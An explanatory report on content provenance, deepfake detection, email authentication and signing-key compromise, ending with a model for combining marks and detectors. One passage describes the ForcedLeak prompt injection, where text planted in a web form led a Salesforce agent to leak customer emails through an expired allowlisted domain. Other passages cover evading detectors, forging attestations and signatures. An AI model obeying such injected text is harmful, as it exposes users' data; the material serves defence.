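Suppose a share c of honest material is signed, and a share m of forged material. If forgers get no signatures (m = 0), a missing signature multiplies the odds that an item is forged by 1.05 when c is 5% and by 20 when c is 95%. If forgers obtain signatures as often as honest people do (m = c), a missing signature doesn't change the odds.

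Rejecting unsigned photographs can be a mistake even when 95% of honest photographs are signed. If only 10 of the 1,000 photographs were fake, about 17% of the unsigned ones would be fake, so the editor would discard about five honest photographs for each fake.

Coverage also differs between groups. If a picture supposedly comes from a news agency that signs everything it sends out, the missing signature is very strong evidence against it. If it comes from an old phone that can't sign, c is 0 and the missing signature is no evidence at all. But the editor needs to confirm which phone took the picture, since anyone with a fake can claim it came from an old phone.

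### How a photograph gets a credential

The main standard for signing photographs and video comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft co-founded. It calls the signed record a content credential. For one of the flood pictures, the process would go like this:

1. When a resident takes the picture, the phone writes a set of statements about it, such as the time, the camera model and whether it came from a lens or an AI model. C2PA calls these assertions.
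2. The phone hashes the picture and the assertions, signs the hashes with a private key, and attaches the whole package, the manifest, to the file.
3. The picture editor crops the photograph. On export, the editing program adds a second manifest, which lists the change and contains a hash of the cropped version. The first manifest stays in the file as a record of the original.
4. A reader's software verifies the signature, checks that the signer's certificate comes from a listed authority, and hashes the picture to see whether it still matches.

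C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export, because each manifest needs a new signature. If someone wants to hide where a picture was taken, a program can remove the location assertion, and the next manifest records the removal. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trusted time-stamps let software check years later whether someone signed a picture while the certificate was valid.

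Like any valid signature, a credential doesn't prove that the content is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe how an accurate credential can discredit an honest photograph. Someone who wants readers to disbelieve the flood picture uses an AI tool to change a small patch of sky, and the tool signs a true statement that AI modified the picture. If a website labels it only "made with AI", readers may dismiss the flood too. Young and colleagues suggest showing where the edit was, with a small copy of the original.

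Credentials are easy to remove, so some companies also put an invisible watermark in the picture. The watermark is a pattern of tiny changes that encodes a reference number, which software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (hashes designed to stay the same after small edits). Only 20 justified high confidence, and in all of them the file matched a hash in a signed manifest. If someone has cropped the picture since the signing, the watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hashes differ. Young and colleagues would show such results to investigators but not to the public.

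### Cameras that sign, platforms that strip

Google's Pixel 10 phone and some cameras from Canon, Leica and Nikon can attach C2PA credentials, although Nikon later had to revoke its certificates. OpenAI and Google attach them to AI-generated pictures. Even so, Young and colleagues expected in January 2026 that most files would have no credential until the standard spread further.

Many credentials also disappear on the way to the reader. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight large social platforms, and all eight removed the credential, according to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was synthetic, in a description they had to open. Ordinary copying can remove credentials too. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that videos from OpenAI's Sora kept their credentials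 when a user clicked the download button but lost them when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as".

Coverage should be measured by the share of honest pictures that reach readers with their credentials intact. If 95% of honest senders sign but platforms strip 80% of credentials, only 19% of honest pictures arrive with one. In the flood example, about 12% of the pictures without credentials would then be fake, compared with 69% if every credential survived.

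Platforms could also read a credential and display a label before removing the credential. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated pictures and videos on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit, in March 2026, in which LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the largest share, 67%, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 pictures. This is partly because the platforms don't all read the same marks. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, the press industry's technical standards body, notes that Pinterest recognised OpenAI's credentials but missed Google's, although both companies use C2PA.

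Young and colleagues describe a California law that addresses this. From January 2027, large platforms must keep provenance data that follows a recognised standard, where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. Makers of cameras and phones sold in the state must offer users a way to attach such data to what they record, starting with devices produced in 2028. Together, these rules could greatly increase the share of material that carries provenance data, but only once most people have replaced their phones.

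### Detectors on pictures they haven't met

Because so few pictures carry credentials, the editor will want to try a detector. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on pictures from known generators when nobody has tried to fool them. If that means 5% errors in each direction, a detector would flag 95 of the 100 fakes and 45 of the 900 honest photographs, so 68% of the flagged pictures would be fake. That is almost the same as the share of fakes among unsigned pictures when 95% of honest photographs are signed. At today's low coverage, the editor can learn far more from a good detector than from a missing credential.

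The results are worse on material that people circulate. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* collected deepfakes from social media in 2024. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5, so a detector that starts near 1 and loses half does no better than guessing.

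One reason is that detectors learn shortcuts. If the real pictures in a test set differ from the fakes in compression or resolution, a detector can score well by learning that difference, which won't help it with a picture from a resident's phone. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the apparent progress on deepfake tests to such shortcuts.

The other difficulty is that detectors can fail on new generators. In *FairTalking-Bench* (2026), a test with videos of people talking, detectors trained on one generator did much worse on seven others. *UniGADD* (2026) describes a new detector that stayed accurate on generators missing from its training. The two results are compatible, because in the basic *UniGADD* test the detector was trained on many generators, with one withheld at a time. A detector trained on many kinds of fake may well recognise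 the next one, but its developer has to keep collecting examples.

Attackers adapt to detectors too. Young and colleagues cite attacks that left some detectors catching fewer than 30% of deepfakes. In their own experiments, retraining a detector on such attacks cut the attackers' success rate from 41% to 2%. They worry most about very good detectors, because people will believe such a detector even when it is wrong.

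### Asking the maker to label the fake

A third design marks the material that readers should be wary of. AI companies attach a credential, a watermark or a visible label to whatever their models produce, and everything without a label is treated as normal. In effect, this design detects only fakes whose makers agreed to mark them.

Suppose that 30 of the 100 fake flood pictures arrive with an intact AI label. The other 70 have no label, either because they were made with open models that don't add one or because someone removed it. The editor can set the 30 aside with some confidence. Of the remaining 970 pictures, 70 are fake, so a missing label lowers the chance that a picture is fake only from 10% to about 7%. Honest photographers benefit from signing, so more of their pictures can be signed as signing becomes easier, but the people whose AI pictures most need a label have the strongest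 reason to remove it.

Marks can usually be removed. Young and colleagues report that novices can erase visible marks and that researchers have removed invisible watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They also point out that anyone who can run a public watermark detector can keep altering a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. A company that keeps its detector private avoids this, but then the picture editor can't use it either.

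An editor who doesn't know which model made a picture may also have to try several companies' detectors in turn. Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude*, for example, covers only Anthropic's models. In August 2026, Indicator found such detectors for six of 13 companies and fooled five of the six. Google's Gemini recognised all five pictures from Google's generator in a NewsGuard test, even with the visible watermark removed, but did poorly on videos from Sora.

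The two kinds of mark can also contradict each other. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced files with both a valid C2PA credential naming a human author and an invisible watermark identifying the picture as AI-generated. Neither check takes the other's result into account, so a program that checks only the credential accepts the picture.

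Platforms can label content without the maker's help. Meta has scanned every advertisement on Facebook and Instagram to do this since June 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*. But if the maker has left no mark, the platform has to rely on a detector.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to their output so that others can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Organisations must also disclose when they publish deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, though the text is exempt if a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

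These duties took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, so it now covers them too. Standard editing, such as spelling correction, is exempt, and the law firm Cobalt notes that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which generally calls for several layers of marking, so that a picture that loses its credential may still have a watermark.

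The law will raise the share of AI content that has a label, and it should catch careless deceivers who use a mainstream service. It does much less to constrain a swindler who runs an open model on a private computer. California is trying to address that case by regulating the websites that distribute models. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer a generator that adds no lasting marks.

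Labels can also mislead readers about honest work. Masnick (2026) objects on the technology site Techdirt that a label meaning only "some AI was used" groups people writing in a second language, and some disabled people, with deceivers. He was discussing watermarks that Anthropic had added to its models' text because of the EU rules. Young and colleagues report that paraphrasing defeats every known method of watermarking text, so those watermarks are also unlikely to stop a determined deceiver.

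### A mark that did spread

Email has gone further than photography in marking honest material. It combines three standards, all of which use the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domains:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain list the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** has the sending server sign each message. The owner publishes the public key.
- **DMARC** lets the owner tell receiving servers what to do when a message with that domain in its "From" line passes neither check. The choices are to take no action, to quarantine the message (usually in the spam folder) or to reject it.

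If a stranger emails the accountant using a bank's address, both checks should fail, and the accountant's mail provider then looks up what the bank wants done with mail that fails.

Few domain owners had a reason to set up DMARC until the large mail providers required it. Google and Yahoo began requiring it from bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. In November 2025, Gmail started rejecting messages that didn't comply. Among 1.8 million of the most visited domains, the number with a valid DMARC record rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 858,782 in 2025 and 937,931 in early 2026, according to DMARC Report. Google credits its rules with a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail inboxes.

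However, the providers accept a record that asks for no action, and many owners went no further. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, found in July 2026 that only 46.9% of the DMARC records among the top million domains told receivers to quarantine or reject every failing message. The commonest record, which 58,064 domains had published character for character, asked for nothing. Coverage also depends heavily on the sample. EasyDMARC (2026) reports adoption of 95% in the Fortune 500 and 52.1% in the sample of 1.8 million, whereas DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) puts it at 30.4% of 5.5 million domains, with 12.8% enforcing. (Both companies work on DMARC commercially, but their figures fit Berezin's reasonably well.)

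Spammers can do all of this too. The stranger can register a domain such as invoice-archive.example, publish the three records and send the accountant mail that passes every check, because the checks only confirm that the mail came from that domain. In the formula, m has risen along with c, so a missing mark is weaker evidence of spam than the adoption figures suggest. The marks still make it harder to forge the bank's exact address, and they give mail providers a stable name to attach a reputation to, but the providers still need spam filters. If platforms began to favour signed photographs, deceivers would presumably get certificates too.

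### People without certificates

Honest people who can't sign are worse off as coverage grows. At 5% coverage, almost nobody else signs either, but at 95% the fakes outnumber the 45 honest residents with old phones two to one. Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of unsigned media as credentials spread, and they mention citizens who film human rights abuses without access to the right tools. They say other contextual or forensic evidence may be necessary for such material. The picture editor can treat an unsigned photograph as unchecked rather than fake, and take the time to telephone the sender, ask for the frames taken just before and after, and compare the street with other pictures of it.

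Signing can be dangerous for people who are able to do it. Masnick retells a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with C2PA credentials because her foreign distributors require it, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to reporters. She hasn't used any AI, yet the file's credentials could reveal who she is. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* announced a report with seven scenarios about identification, profiling and surveillance.

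C2PA replies that nobody has to sign under their own name. Its *Due Diligence Actions* lists anonymous and pseudonymous signing and the removal of sensitive assertions, and states that the process requires no sensitive information. If the filmmaker signs ten videos with one pseudonymous key, reporters who verify the first few have some reason to trust the rest. But anyone who connects her to one video also connects her to the other nine. She could avoid this by using a new key for each video, but she would lose her track record.

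Privacy-preserving credentials can help with part of this problem. A zero-knowledge proof can let a developer prove a model's test score without revealing the model. It could likewise let a journalist prove that she holds a valid press credential without revealing which one. The issuer would still know her name, and would need a way to cancel a stolen credential without learning who had used it where.

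These options protect the filmmaker only if her software offers them and her distributors accept the result. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products built on the standard may override the standard's privacy guidance. It also quotes C2PA's own assessment of harms, where C2PA acknowledges that use of these tools "may result in human rights violations".

The remaining concern is the power of those who issue marks and decide which ones count. According to C2PA (2025), any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the published requirements can join the trust list. This addresses the fear of a single issuer well, since someone rejected by one authority can go to another. But C2PA still writes the requirements, and WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (2025) describes C2PA's members as mainly technology and news media companies.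 WITNESS, which takes part in C2PA, wants civil society to have a place in C2PA's governance.

Experience with email suggests that having many issuers isn't enough. Anyone with a domain can publish the three records without an issuer's permission, yet people who run their own small servers often struggle to get their messages accepted. Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of the popular domains that Berezin measured, and a few large photo and video platforms could have the same control over signed pictures. A resident with an old phone would lose only a little time if the platforms gave unsigned pictures an extra check, but hardly anyone would see what that resident filmed if they hid unsigned pictures altogether.

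## What happens when a key, a signer or a verifier is compromised?

If platforms favour signed pictures, a key that can sign them becomes worth stealing. The same goes for the accountant's key, a software publisher's key and the key inside a chip.

Suppose an attacker sends an agent 1,000 hostile orders. A detector that catches 98% of them lets 20 through, and its 980 alarms alert the company to the attack. If the attacker has the accountant's private key instead, all 1,000 orders pass without any search for wording that works, and the log shows 1,000 valid signatures, which could pass for a busy day. Only the key's permissions limit the damage, so the attacker can empty the Invoices folder but can't open the payroll files.

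An attacker can also gain this power without stealing a key. In several of the best-documented cases, every key stayed with its rightful owner.

### An expired name on an allowlist

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep customer records, and its Agentforce product lets them build agents that work with those records. In 2025 the security firm Noma found a flaw in Agentforce, which it named ForcedLeak. An attacker could hide a prompt injection in an enquiry sent through a company's public web form, and an agent would later read it. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* gives the example of an agent that puts customers' email addresses in a link to an image on the attacker's server. Loading the image sends the addresses to that server.

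Salesforce had a safeguard against this, a list of the domains its pages could contact. But one domain on the list, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for about five dollars. The safeguard then allowed traffic to a server Salesforce didn't control. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's description of the domain as "a trusted exfiltration channel".

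Checking the server's certificate wouldn't have helped. Certification authorities (CAs) issue ordinary web certificates to whoever controls a domain, so the new owner could have obtained a genuine one. An allowlist entry also doesn't change when its domain expires, so the list's maintainer has no reason to look at it again.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce deployed its main fix 42 days later, on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT. Salesforce recovered the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), stopped its agents from sending output to any address outside a list of trusted ones. The fix is sensible, but it adds another allowlist, and someone has to keep each domain on it registered or remove that domain from the list.

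### The camera that signed a flying pug

In August 2025 Nikon enabled its Z6 III camera to attach C2PA credentials to photographs. Within days a photographer, Adam Horshack, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, could make it sign an image from a camera without a certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The key never left the camera, but the camera had put a genuine signature on an image that was not a photograph.

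Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but withdrawing the existing ones was harder. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that cameras that already had a certificate could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Later that month Nikon told owners that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the Z6 III.

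This also cancelled the credentials on genuine photographs. A trusted time-stamp can normally keep signatures made before a compromise valid, but here the flaw had been present since the service began, so no signatures predated it.

Even after the revocation, the pug image kept passing verification. The standard software for checking credentials can look up whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, but the available tools didn't do this by default. When Horshack turned the lookup on, the image failed. A picture editor who used an online checker that September would probably have seen a valid credential from a real Nikon. Nikon couldn't fix this because other people maintain the tools. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* likewise describes weaknesses that Nikon could not simply close. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn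 the lookup on by default.

### When the publisher is the way in

The most damaging case of this kind is still the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion program monitored the networks of large companies and government departments. Attackers broke into SolarWinds' build system for Orion and inserted their code before the company signed the finished update. SolarWinds then signed it as usual, so any customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update in 2020, and the attackers chose a much smaller number of them, including several US government departments, for further break-ins.

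In the xz case of 2024, the signer was the attacker. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions to xz, a compression program included in most versions of Linux, and had become one of its maintainers. Jia Tan released two versions containing a backdoor and was entitled to sign both. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor after wondering why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should.

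Makers of AI tools face the same problem. In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload to the PyPI repository two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that many programs use to call different companies' AI models. PyPI accepted them because they came from the right account. The added code searched each machine it ran on for passwords and access keys, which attackers can use to take over more publishers' accounts. The attack came to light quickly because a bug in the code made a programmer's computer run out of memory.

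A developer who had pinned LiteLLM to an earlier version by its hash would not have installed the malicious versions, but pinning also delays security fixes.

### Forged statements from genuine chips

An attestation depends on a key that is supposed to stay inside the processor. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the hardware that protects such keys. Teams at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers mostly at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap and TEE.fail.

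| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | Read protected memory on Intel machines and got round attestation on AMD ones |
| WireTap | DDR4 | about $1,000 | Recovered an Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | Recovered Intel attestation keys, and other secret keys from protected AMD machines |

WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM all use a small circuit board placed between the processor and a memory module. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the encryption on these server chips always turns the same value at the same address into the same scrambled pattern. An attacker who knows that a pattern stands for zero can recognize zero whenever that pattern reappears at that address. WireTap and TEE.fail record such repetitions while the processor makes a signature, and work out the signing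 key from them. Battering RAM instead redirects the processor's requests to memory that the attacker has chosen.

The attacker has to open the server, install the board and control the operating system. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. That limit is reasonable for a hospital that rents a machine in a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring when a supplier runs an attested evaluation on its own server. The attestation is meant to stop that supplier from cheating, and the supplier can open the case whenever it likes. With the extracted key, it could skip the test and sign a record stating that its model resisted 490 of 500 attacks.

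TEE.fail also showed that a forged Intel attestation could undermine NVIDIA's protected GPUs, which rely on a protected processor beside them. Evaluations on large models need such GPUs, so the accountant's firm can't avoid the problem by asking for newer ones. It could insist that the test run at a large cloud company, to keep the supplier away from the server. The firm would then be trusting the cloud company, and it would need evidence of where the machine was, which the chip's signature alone doesn't provide.

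### Weaker mathematics

Attackers can also forge a signature if they find a weakness in the algorithm. With the toy RSA key used earlier, the signature for 4 is 16 and the signature for 5 is 14. Multiplying them gives 224, which leaves 26 when divided by 33, and 26 is a valid signature for 4 × 5 = 20, the hash of WIPE. An attacker who can get the device to sign bare numbers can therefore forge a signed order to wipe the folder without learning the private key.

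Google DeepMind's November 2026 findings on 1024-bit RSA, an older key size, include a far more elaborate attack that exploits the same property. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes how two AI agents repeated a forgery that another group had carried out in September. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and needed no human debugging. Their calculation took 3.2 days and 391 core-years (years of computing on one processor core), compared with five months and 1,380 core-years for the earlier group. Most of the gain came from faster code and better organisation. Breaking the same key by factoring its large public number into two primes would have taken 500,000 to a million core-years.

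The attack needs about four billion signatures on numbers that the attacker chooses. At 1,000 signatures a second, collecting them would take 46 days, so a company that counts its signing requests has a good chance of noticing. DeepMind simulated the signing device in software, whereas the earlier group used real hardware. The attack doesn't apply if the device hashes each message itself, because the attacker then can't choose the numbers being signed. Standard padding, which surrounds the hash with fixed bytes, doesn't hinder the attack if the caller controls at least 65 of the block's 128 bytes.

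A second DeepMind paper describes a method for factoring many 1024-bit keys at once. After a preparation step that takes about as much computation as breaking one key, each key would take roughly a thirtieth of the usual amount. Breaking 100 keys, including the preparation, would take about as much computation as breaking 4.3 keys separately. The saving comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has implemented the method yet.

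Neither paper shows how to break RSA keys of 2048 bits or more, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that these keys are still secure. NIST's rules have long prohibited new signatures with 1024-bit keys but allow software to check old ones. That exception will become risky as forgery gets cheaper, since a forger can put an old date on a new document. Requiring an independent time-stamp from the period would expose the false date, provided that the time-stamp itself uses a stronger key.

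The factoring record is also approaching 1024 bits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit number in September. Ordinary computers still cannot factor the much larger numbers in 2048-bit keys.

The outlook for other current signatures became less clear on 2 December 2026. The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The three US agencies, responsible for cybersecurity policy, code-making and infrastructure, saw no immediate and widespread threat, but they didn't name the affected systems, as Paoletto points out in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Separate NSA guidance lists several methods for operators of national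 security systems to remove. Some of these are widely used to secure websites, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI has broken modern encryption. The following day, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's recent results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. These are algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, including two signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. NIST still wants organisations to adopt these standards faster and cryptographers to re-examine their projections in light of AI.

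Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic reports that one of its researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, halved the effective key size of HAWK, a candidate for another NIST signature standard. With the effective key size halved, an attack that once needed 2¹²⁸ steps would need only 2⁶⁴. Because HAWK is still a candidate, NIST can reject or strengthen it before people depend on it. For algorithms already in use, developers need a way to replace them without rebuilding the whole system, and publishers need to re-sign important old files while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

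### From theft to revocation

Suppose a thief copies the accountant's private key on 1 March, and the programs that check signatures download a new list of revoked certificates every nine days.

| Date | What happens | Do the thief's orders still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The thief copies the key | Yes |
| 10 April | The accountant finds orders in the log that nobody at the firm gave | Yes |
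| 11 April | The CA revokes the certificate | Yes, wherever a program has the old list |
| 20 April | The last program downloads the new list | No |

The thief has 50 days, 40 of them before anyone suspects anything. Halving the ten days after discovery would save five days. Halving the time to discovery would save 20. If the certificate expires first, the thief's time ends then, so in general

exposure = the smaller of (time left before expiry) and (time to discovery + time to revoke + time for verifiers to learn of it).

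Short-lived keys therefore help most when discovery is slow. If thefts happen at random points in a certificate's life, a 398-day certificate has on average about 199 days left when its key is stolen, and a 47-day certificate has about 24. The 47-day certificate would more than halve the 50 days in the example. But if the thief still has access to the accountant's computer, they can copy the replacement key too, so expiry doesn't help until someone discovers the break-in.

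How long discovery takes varies enormously, as the publishers' and Nikon's cases show.

| Case | Problem began | It came to light | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | March 2020 | December 2020 | The security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network |
| xz | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | An engineer looked into slow logins |
| Nikon Z6 III | 27 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | An owner experimented with the camera |
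| LiteLLM | 24 March 2026 | The same day | The malicious code crashed a computer |

No signature check failed in any of these cases. People discovered the compromises by noticing odd behaviour, which is what a detector looks for, and two of the discoveries involved a good deal of luck. A quieter attack on LiteLLM might have lasted for weeks. A company that requires signatures on everything therefore still needs to monitor its trusted sources, for example with an alarm that goes off when the accountant's key signs 1,000 deletions in an hour. False alarms are a problem here too, because accountants sometimes have legitimate reasons to clear out folders.

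### Making a stolen key less useful

A company can keep its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request but doesn't release the key, so a thief can't copy it. Malware on the accountant's computer can still get the module to sign an order, because the module can't detect that the accountant didn't write it. Nikon's camera had the same problem. With the module, though, the thief can sign only until the company cuts off access. Having the accountant confirm each deletion on a separate screen would help further, provided the screen shows what the order will delete.

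Requiring several signatures means that one stolen key isn't enough. Suppose that three managers hold keys, that deleting a folder requires any two of them, and that each key has a probability p of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each manager's key has a 1% chance of being stolen and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are stolen is about 0.03%, or one in 3,400. The firm can also carry on if one manager loses a key. But the thefts won't be independent if all three managers use the same compromised mail program. Three signatures wouldn't have helped at SolarWinds either if every signer had received the same infected file. It would be better for each signer to build the program separately from the source code and compare hashes before signing. That would probably have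 exposed code that the attackers inserted in one build system, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor that a trusted maintainer had written into the source.

Public logs deal with another kind of failure, in which a CA issues a certificate to the wrong person. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, obtained a certificate for Google's domains. Attackers used it for weeks to intercept the connections of people in Iran. Google had no way to know the certificate existed until a user's browser, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys, raised a warning.

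Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. CAs submit the certificates they issue, and the major browsers now reject a public certificate without signed evidence that it has gone to the logs. Each log hashes its entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing or removing an old entry would change that final hash, so outsiders who have kept it can detect tampering by the log's operator. They can also check one entry without downloading the whole log. In a log of a million certificates, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that a particular one is there, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

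A log lets a domain's owner find out about a false certificate, if the owner is looking, but it doesn't stop a CA from issuing one. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian CA called Fina issued 12 certificates covering 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used service run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice them until September 2025, and it acknowledged that its alerts had failed. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

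Publishers can log signatures on models and datasets in the same way. If verifiers accept only logged signatures, a publisher can check the log and spot a signature that a thief made on a poisoned model with its stolen key. A log would not have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because it would have shown only the company's own signature on an update it had meant to release.

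## When should the two designs be combined?

The signature on the malicious SolarWinds update was valid, so customers could have caught it only by noticing what the program did. This seems to be a reason to use marks and detectors together, but the benefit depends on how they are combined. Accepting anything that passes either check lets in more attacks than using one check alone.

### A model with four numbers

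Suppose a system receives a mixture of honest and hostile items, and let

- c be coverage, the share of honest items that carry a valid mark
- k be the share of hostile items that carry one, through theft, deception or simply applying for it
- t be the share of hostile items that the detector catches
- f be the share of honest items that the detector wrongly flags.

A system that uses only marks admits a share k of the hostile items and rejects a share 1 − c of the honest ones. A system that uses only a detector admits a share 1 − t of the hostile items and rejects a share f of the honest ones. The marks-only system therefore admits fewer hostile items when k < 1 − t, and rejects fewer honest ones when 1 − c < f.

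The condition on k is often easy to meet. If a detector misses 5% of attacks, marks do better as long as fewer than 5% of attacks carry a valid mark. The condition on c is much harder to meet, since matching a detector with 1% false alarms requires marks on 99% of legitimate inputs. A company can reach that for its managers' orders to an agent, because it can give every manager a key, but nobody can reach it for web pages or email.

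In this example, 1,000 of a million items are hostile, with c = 60%, k = 1%, t = 95% and f = 1%. We assume for now that errors are independent, so whether an item has a mark doesn't affect whether the detector judges it correctly.

| Design | Hostile items admitted | Honest items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Marks alone | 10 | 399,600 |
| Detector alone | 50 | 9,990 |
| Admit marked items, screen the rest | about 60 | 3,996 |
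| Require both a mark and a clean screening | 0.5 | 405,594 |

Admitting marked items and screening the rest is the gentlest design for honest senders, who lose an item only if it has no mark and also sets off a false alarm. But it gives attackers two ways in. Ten hostile items enter on their marks, and the detector misses 5% of the other 990. The share admitted is

k + (1 − k)(1 − t),

which can never be smaller than k or than 1 − t. Requiring both a mark and a clean screening makes the attacker beat both, so the share falls to k(1 − t), but every honest item without a mark is lost.

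John Daugman, who developed iris-recognition algorithms, worked out the same trade-off for identity checks in *Combining Multiple Biometrics*. He considers one test that errs once in 100 tries and another that errs once in 1,000. On 100,000 impostors and 100,000 genuine users, the better test alone makes 200 errors. Combining the tests raises the total to 1,100, nearly all of them impostors let in if passing either test is enough, or genuine users turned away if both are required.

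### Putting a price on an attack

The four designs come from two decisions: whether to screen marked items, and whether to admit unmarked items that pass the screening. We can evaluate each decision separately.

Screening the marked items stops 9.5 attacks and loses 5,994 honest items, or about 630 for each attack stopped. Refusing unmarked items that have passed the screening stops 49.5 attacks and loses 395,604 honest items, or about 8,000 for each.

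If an attack does as much harm as losing 100 honest items, the system should admit marked items and screen the rest. If it does as much harm as losing 2,000, the system should screen everything and admit whatever passes, marked or not. Requiring both a mark and a passed screening is worthwhile only if an attack does more harm than losing 8,000 honest items. An agent that summarises newsletters is probably near the bottom of this scale, and one that pays invoices may well be at the top.

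With these numbers, marks alone are never the best choice, because anyone willing to give up 8,000 honest items to stop an attack should also be willing to give up 630. But they can be the best choice when coverage is nearly complete and the detector is poor, as with orders to empty the Invoices folder.

Letting marked items skip the detector also raises the share of its alarms that are real from about 9% to about 19%. This is because the unmarked items it still screens include nearly all the attacks but fewer than half of the honest items.

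### When the attacker picks the route

An attacker who knows the design will work on whichever part is easier to beat. In a hypothetical case, attackers might rewrite their attacks and cut the detector's catch rate from 95% to 10%, or learn to get valid marks for half of their items.

| Hostile items admitted, out of 1,000 | Detector catches 10% | Half of attacks carry marks |
|---|---|---|
| Marks alone | 10 | 500 |
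| Detector alone | 900 | 50 |
| Admit marked items, screen the rest | 901 | 525 |
| Require both | 9 | 25 |

Admitting marked items and screening the rest is at best as secure as its weaker part. Requiring every item to have a mark and pass the detector limits the damage when one part fails, but the figure of 0.5 in the original example assumes that the two parts fail independently. If the detector misses every hostile item that obtains a mark, the system admits 10, which is 20 times as many. Such overlap could easily happen, because a stranger who words an order as dull office business is more likely both to get the finance director to forward it with a signature and to get it past the detector. The design that admits items on either ground lets in between 50 and 60 hostile items whether or not the failures are independent.

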